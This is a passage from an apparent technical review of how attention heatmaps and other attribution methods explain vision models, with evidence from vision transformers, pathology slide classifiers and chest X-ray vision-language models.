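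The opposite test, which puts one patch into an otherwise empty image, avoids redundancy but removes the patch's context. A patch of fur may help identify a dog only alongside the patches around it. Izadi and colleagues try to keep that context by swapping activations, the vectors inside the network, instead of pixels. They run the network on the photograph and then on a blank image, copying the vectors of one patch and its immediate neighbours from the first run into the second through the first two thirds of the layers. The patch's importance is the resulting score for the class in question. They stop before the last third because attention there increasingly mixes background into the patches that show the object.

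They compared this method with deleting the same group of patches from the photograph and with pasting that group into a blank image. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, in points, for four large vision transformers. A higher difference is better.

| Network | Delete patches from the photograph | Paste patches into a blank image | Swap activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 10.9 | 13.9 | 30.8 |
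| CLIP-L | 12.0 | 31.5 | 41.5 |
| DINOv2-L | 20.4 | 29.6 | 37.0 |
| DeiT3-L | 18.8 | 31.2 | 33.3 |

Swapping activations does best on all four, but its lead over pasting is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. For pasting, the paper reports smaller differences between the insertion and deletion scores than the scores themselves give. For CLIP-L, for example, it reports a difference of 14.9, but the two scores are 31.5 points apart. The table above uses differences calculated from the published scores. The deletion score also relies on a constant fill, so a method gets no credit for finding an important region that already has that colour.

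The scores hardly changed whether the blank image was black, white, the mean colour or either of two kinds of noise. This is reassuring for photographs of objects, where the evidence is usually something present, but not for cases where the evidence is something missing. Copying the gap of the ring into an empty ring changes nothing, so the head's output stays at 0. Copying only the inked patch on the far left gives −0.70, a stronger signal for "gap on the right" than the real ring produces. The test would therefore rate the left patch as important, although the complete ring also contains it, and the gap as irrelevant.

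In a deep network, a blank patch can also score highly because its token has collected information about the object, as tokens over plain background often do. The swap then carries that information into the blank image.

A swap in the other direction suits missing evidence better. It copies the activations of the inked patch from a complete ring into the ring with the gap. In a single layer, this is the same as filling the gap with ink. In a deep network, repeating the swap at successive layers would show how deep into the network the answer depends on that patch. Once other tokens carry the information that the patch is empty, replacing the patch's own vector is too late to change the answer.

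### Needing the token or needing the emptiness

Deleting a token tests whether the model depends on that token, not whether it depends on the region being empty. A patch of sky that serves as an attention sink may be essential to the network, yet the network might give the same answer if the sky contained a cloud, as long as some token could still act as the sink. In that case, deleting the patch changes the output but filling it doesn't, which is the reverse of what happens with the gap in the ring.

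If both tests change the output, as with the 192 blanks, the model may be responding to the amount of blank space. If neither does, the region probably has little effect on the answer, although another fill pattern could still show that the answer depends on it.

Filling a blank region can add new evidence to the image, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model relied on the emptiness. When Hesse and colleagues pasted crops into photographs, most of the changed predictions disappeared once the crops could only suppress activations. A simpler control is to paste the same pattern into a different blank area. If a signature changes the answer wherever it is pasted on the page, the model is reacting to the signature, and the test has shown nothing special about the empty box. Pasting a smudge of similar size and darkness into the box checks whether any mark there would have the same effect.

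Real pairs of images, such as the same form scanned before and after signing, avoid the artificial edges that pasting leaves. Where no such pairs exist, non-target attribution is a partial substitute, because it searches real images of other classes for the missing pattern.

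## Evidence from medical images, where much of the picture is blank

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope. A scan of one slide can have up to ten billion pixels, and much of it is usually bare glass. The training label typically describes the whole slide, for example as containing a tumour, so most models use multiple instance learning, often with the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues. Researchers and doctors then view the attention weights as a heatmap to check that the model relies on real signs of disease or to search for new ones.

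Slides are therefore useful for testing how attention treats blank regions. Bare glass is uniform and carries no information about the disease, but it is not a zero input, because white pixels have values above 2 after ImageNet normalisation. Training could give it a high or low attention score.

### Two models that kept some background

In *Whole Slide Images based Cancer Survival Prediction*, Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict the survival of patients with colorectal cancer from whole slide images. About half of a typical slide is background, and although they selected tissue patches by pixel value, some empty patches remained. The model groups each patient's patches into 6 to 12 clusters of similar appearance and gives each cluster one attention weight. In the published examples, clusters from tumour regions had high weights, while those from normal tissue and background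 had low weights.

Clustering also limits how much a large number of blanks can dilute the weight on other patches. In the earlier ink example, the four inked patches' share of the weight fell from 87% to 30% as the number of blanks rose from 12 to 192. If the inked patches formed one cluster and the blanks another, with the same scores as before, the ink would get 95% of the weight with either number of blanks.

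The examples are weak evidence about background, though. Yao and colleagues rescaled the weights so that the cluster with the lowest weight always appears as 0 and the one with the highest as 1. They also showed only a few slides, and their model ranked pairs of patients correctly about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2024), in *Masked Attention as a Mechanism for Improving Interpretability of Vision Transformers*, found high attention weights on background in a model that grades prostate cancer using three transformers. The first turns each tile of 256 by 256 pixels into a vector, the second combines 64 tiles into a region, and the third combines the regions into a slide. The researchers discarded regions with less than 10% tissue, but the remaining regions still contained some completely empty tiles. Some of these tiles were bright in the second transformer's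 attention heatmaps.

They then set the attention scores of all empty tiles to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. This mask changed the heatmaps, but agreement with the reference grades on the test slides was 0.899 both with and without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

The result shows that a model can grade these slides equally well without the empty tiles. The original model may still have used them, since Grisi and colleagues appear to have trained the two versions separately. A model trained with the mask can learn to do without empty tiles, while the original may have come to depend on them, for instance as attention sinks. Masking the empty tiles in the original model without retraining it would test this.

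Grisi and colleagues describe the masked heatmaps as more accurate. But the empty tiles are dark in those maps because the software sets their weights to zero, so their darkness isn't evidence of what the model learned.

The two studies' results may differ because of how the models are designed. Tiles exchange information in the grading model, while each patch's vector in the survival model comes from that patch alone. Neither study tested this explanation, and the studies also differ in task, data and colour scaling.

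### Slides without their empty tiles

Most pipelines delete empty tiles before the model receives them, so the question of how it would weight them doesn't arise. For some tasks this makes a large difference. In *No negatives needed*, D'Amato, van der Laak and Ciompi (2025) removed bare glass with a segmentation network, then trained models to estimate the percentage of a slide's tissue that is tumour. Their simplest model averages its predictions for all tiles. If half of the tiles were bare glass with a correct prediction of 0, a slide with 30% tumour in its tissue would come out at 15%.

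A heatmap from such a pipeline doesn't show how the model treats blank areas. The glass looks dark or uncoloured because it never had a weight. Tissue that the segmentation network misclassifies as glass looks the same, even if it contains a tumour.

Deleting the empty tiles also removes most of the information about gaps in the tissue. Ordinary attention pooling does not use tile positions, so it cannot detect where a gap was. Some other designs receive the tiles' coordinates and could infer the gaps from them, but Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, found that strong models may hardly use the coordinates. When they shuffled the coordinates but kept every tile's vector, several models, including a transformer designed to use context, classified a set of breast cancer slides almost as accurately as before.

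Li and Su suggest that the mix of tissue types is easier to learn than their arrangement. Once a model predicts well from the mix alone, it has little error left from which to learn to use positions. A heatmap shows each tile in its place on the slide, so it can suggest that the arrangement affected the prediction even when it did not.

### How well heatmaps find the evidence

These pipelines remove the glass, so evaluations of pathology heatmaps mostly concern tissue. The evaluations still show how far a reader can trust a dark area on a heatmap.

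Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, tested attention pooling by adding artificial marks to slides from CAMELYON16, a public set of 399 lymph node slides. They altered tiles only in slides with metastases, using a blur, a red pen line or the words "Clever Hans", so a model trained on these slides can use the marks as a shortcut. On test slides where adding the marks changed the prediction, the researchers checked whether marked tiles were over-represented among the 20% of tiles with the most attention. As marks became more common, the maps highlighted them more reliably, though this varied with the type of mark.

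The test is lenient. If half of a slide's tiles have marks, its map passes when slightly more than half of the top tiles have them. The test also covers only marks that are present. A model could also learn that a slide without marks is healthy, much like the skin-lesion shortcut that Hesse and colleagues studied, and no tile in an unmarked slide could show this.

#### Maps that favour normal tissue

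D'Amato and colleagues compared heatmaps with the true outlines of tumours. In their version of attention pooling, each tile has a tumour prediction and an attention weight, and the estimate for the slide is the weighted average of the predictions. They scored each heatmap by the probability that a randomly chosen tumour tile ranks above a randomly chosen normal one. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a lower score means that normal tiles tend to rank higher. They also repeated the training with random errors of up to 30 percentage points in the labels.

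| Slides | Attention, exact labels | Tile predictions, exact labels | Attention, noisy labels | Tile predictions, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, surgical | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Colon, surgical | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Lymph nodes | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Colon, biopsies | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Skin | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With exact labels, the model's estimates for the two sets of surgical slides had a correlation above 0.95 with the true percentages, but its attention ranked tiles only slightly better than chance. Some attention maps highlighted the tumour, while others were inverted and highlighted normal tissue. With noisy labels, most maps in both surgical sets were inverted. Reversing the colon maps would have raised their score from 0.22 to 0.78.

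The task probably explains much of this. An even average of correct tile predictions already gives the right percentage, and the model without attention did about as well on the surgical slides. Moving weight towards the tumour would therefore help little, and moving too much would make the estimate too high.

A change in the training target supports this explanation. D'Amato and colleagues also trained models to predict the fifth root of the tumour share, which turns 1% into 0.40 and 20% into 0.72. If only 1% of the tiles contain tumour, those tiles then have to produce a large part of the estimate, which is easier if they get more weight. With this target, the score for attention on the lymph nodes rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

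#### Six explanation methods compared

In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) tested six explanation methods in 60 settings, which combined ten datasets, two networks for turning tiles into vectors, and three types of model: attention pooling, transformers and Mamba, which processes the tiles as a sequence. The tasks included detecting tumours, estimating gene activity and predicting survival.

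For each heatmap, they removed the tiles in steps of 1%, once from the highest score to the lowest and once in reverse, and recorded the model's output. Because these models accept any number of tiles, the removed ones don't have to be filled with a replacement colour. If a map is faithful, the output falls quickly when the highest-scoring tiles are removed first and slowly when they are removed last, so the area between the two curves measures how faithful the map is.

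They then ranked the six methods and a random map from 1 to 7 on every slide. A method called Single had the best average rank, 1.8. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, averaged 2.1, and Integrated Gradients averaged 2.8. Attention and two simpler gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention did better in classification than in the other tasks, but was often close to random overall.

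Single runs the model on one tile at a time and uses the output as that tile's score. In attention pooling, a tile on its own always has a weight of 1, so the attention weights don't affect Single's scores. Single was still the best method for attention-pooling models.

Attention is at a disadvantage in this test because its weights have no sign to show whether a tile counts for or against a class. An attention map can therefore rank a tile that counts against the class as highly as the strongest evidence for it.

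Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also compared maps with direct measurements of gene activity across four breast cancer slides. The models had learned only from totals for larger areas. For one gene, the maps from the three best methods correlated with the local measurements at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the slides. Attention maps had consistently lower correlations.

#### Evidence in the dark tiles

Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, tested whether the tiles with the most attention are enough to support a prediction, and whether the prediction depends on them. Keeping only those tiles lowered the F1 score by 0.078 on average across nine model designs and nine datasets, while removing them changed it by only 0.033. The remaining tiles together therefore supported the predictions better than the high-attention tiles did, although there were many more of them.

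One reason is that a slide can contain the same evidence several times. On a set of breast slides, Li and Su searched for small groups of tiles that, on their own, preserved the model's answer and lowered its probability by no more than 0.05. When groups were limited to eight tiles, 73% of the slides had at least two such groups with no tiles in common. Randomly chosen groups almost never met these criteria. So a dark tile can contain enough evidence for the diagnosis even if the model would give the same answer without it.

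### When the finding is that nothing is there

Heatmaps are hardest to interpret when the diagnosis is negative. Under the standard rule of multiple instance learning, a slide is positive if at least one tile is positive and negative otherwise, so no single tile makes a slide negative. But the attention weights still have to sum to 1, and the usual colour scaling gives every slide a brightest area.

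Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *DTFD-MIL*, found regions of strong attention on slides without tumours and treated them as false positives. *Multi-Scale Relational Graph Convolutional Network for Multiple Instance Learning in Histopathology Images* (2022) reports a similar map for a benign sample of prostate tissue, with attention on benign glands, but concludes that the model used those glands to recognise the sample as benign. An attention map alone is not enough to decide between these interpretations, because it does not show whether a bright tile counts for or against cancer.

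Zhang and colleagues propose a score for each class instead. If the classifier is linear, the score of tile $k$ for class $c$ reduces to

$$L_k^c = a_k\,(w_c \cdot h_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the attention weight, $h_k$ the tile's vector and $w_c$ the classifier's weights for that class. This can distinguish a bright tile that supports "tumour" from one that supports "benign". A softmax over the classes then turns the scores into probabilities. In a two-class task, a tile with almost no attention gets about 50% for each class, so it looks undecided even if its content is clearly benign.

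*xMIL* (2024), an earlier paper from the group that compared the six methods, also reports an example in which neither attention nor Single explained a negative prediction. It proposes a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives tiles positive or negative scores. These scores can show which tiles count against cancer, as the counterfactual attention in CAR-MIL does for handwritten digits, but if a slide has no tumour, there is no tumour region for them to mark.

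Removal tests have a similar problem. If a model follows the standard rule exactly, removing healthy tiles from a negative slide never changes the answer as long as one tile remains. The order of removal therefore makes no difference, so a faithful heatmap and a random one get the same result.

Adding a tumour tile would be more informative, because the answer should then change. Suppose two models each give a score of 0 to all 10,000 benign tiles on a healthy slide, so their heatmaps of that slide are identical. A tumour tile is then added. If the first model gives it a score of 6, the tile gets 3.9% of the weight, and the model might miss the tumour. If the second model gives it a score of 12, the tile gets 94% of the weight, and the model probably would not miss it.

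A heatmap also doesn't show how a model combines evidence from different regions, as Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symb-xMIL*. Their method measures how closely a model's behaviour matches human-readable decision rules. Such a rule could in principle be "negative if no tile contains tumour", which scores for individual tiles cannot express.

### Chest X-rays with a verified region

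Tumour outlines show where the disease is, but a model's answer may depend on something else. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used image editing to find cases in which the answer did depend on the marked region. They took X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings, and asked six vision-language models whether there was evidence of each finding. They kept a case only if it passed three checks:

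- The model answered correctly.
- Its answer changed when an image-editing model removed the finding from the box.
- Its answer stayed the same when the editing model changed the area outside the box.

This left 3,940 cases, about half with direct answers and half with step-by-step reasoning. Xiong and colleagues tested whether 11 existing explanation methods pointed to the boxes. They also tested their own method, MedFocus, which covers one anatomical region at a time and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. The table shows some results, in per cent, for direct answers on one of the three datasets. Overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the predicted and true boxes.

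| Method | Overlap | Share of the highlighted area inside the true box | Share of the true box highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| Attention head | 15.9 | 48.2 | 19.1 |
| Covering small areas (occlusion) | 22.2 | 60.3 | 36.7 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 39.2 | 39.3 | 99.9 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 80.1 |

The maps from attention alone missed most of the region that the answer depended on. Low attention was therefore a poor sign that a region did not matter, even in cases selected for having a clear local cause. Attention weighted by gradients had the highest overlap of the existing methods, but its maps covered nearly all of every true box and a large area outside, as a map that highlights the whole picture would.

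Part of the failure came from the threshold that turned heatmaps into boxes. When Xiong and colleagues tuned it for each method and model, the average overlap for the attention head rose from 14.0% to 25.3% across the three datasets. MedFocus, which needs no such threshold, reached 37.9%.

MedFocus probably has an advantage on the dataset in the table, because it takes its list of anatomical regions from that dataset. On VinDr-CXR, another of the three datasets, its overlap was only 14.9%, compared with 13.6% for occlusion. MedFocus also covers regions by setting their pixels to zero, which changes a dark area less than a bright one. This could matter for a collapsed lung, which appears partly as a dark area without the usual lung markings.

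The three checks were also very selective. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3% of the direct-answer cases passed. Xiong and colleagues note that the checks may exclude answers that rely on the whole picture, such as those that compare the heart's width with the chest's. The results therefore apply to answers with a clear local cause.

The study tests only explanations of "yes" answers, because every question is about a finding that experts had marked. Its edited pictures could also be used to test explanations of "no" answers. The model answers "no" after the edit and "yes" again when the original pixels in the box are restored, so the box is causally relevant to the "no" even though it no longer contains the finding. Researchers could check whether an explanation of the "no" highlights the box.
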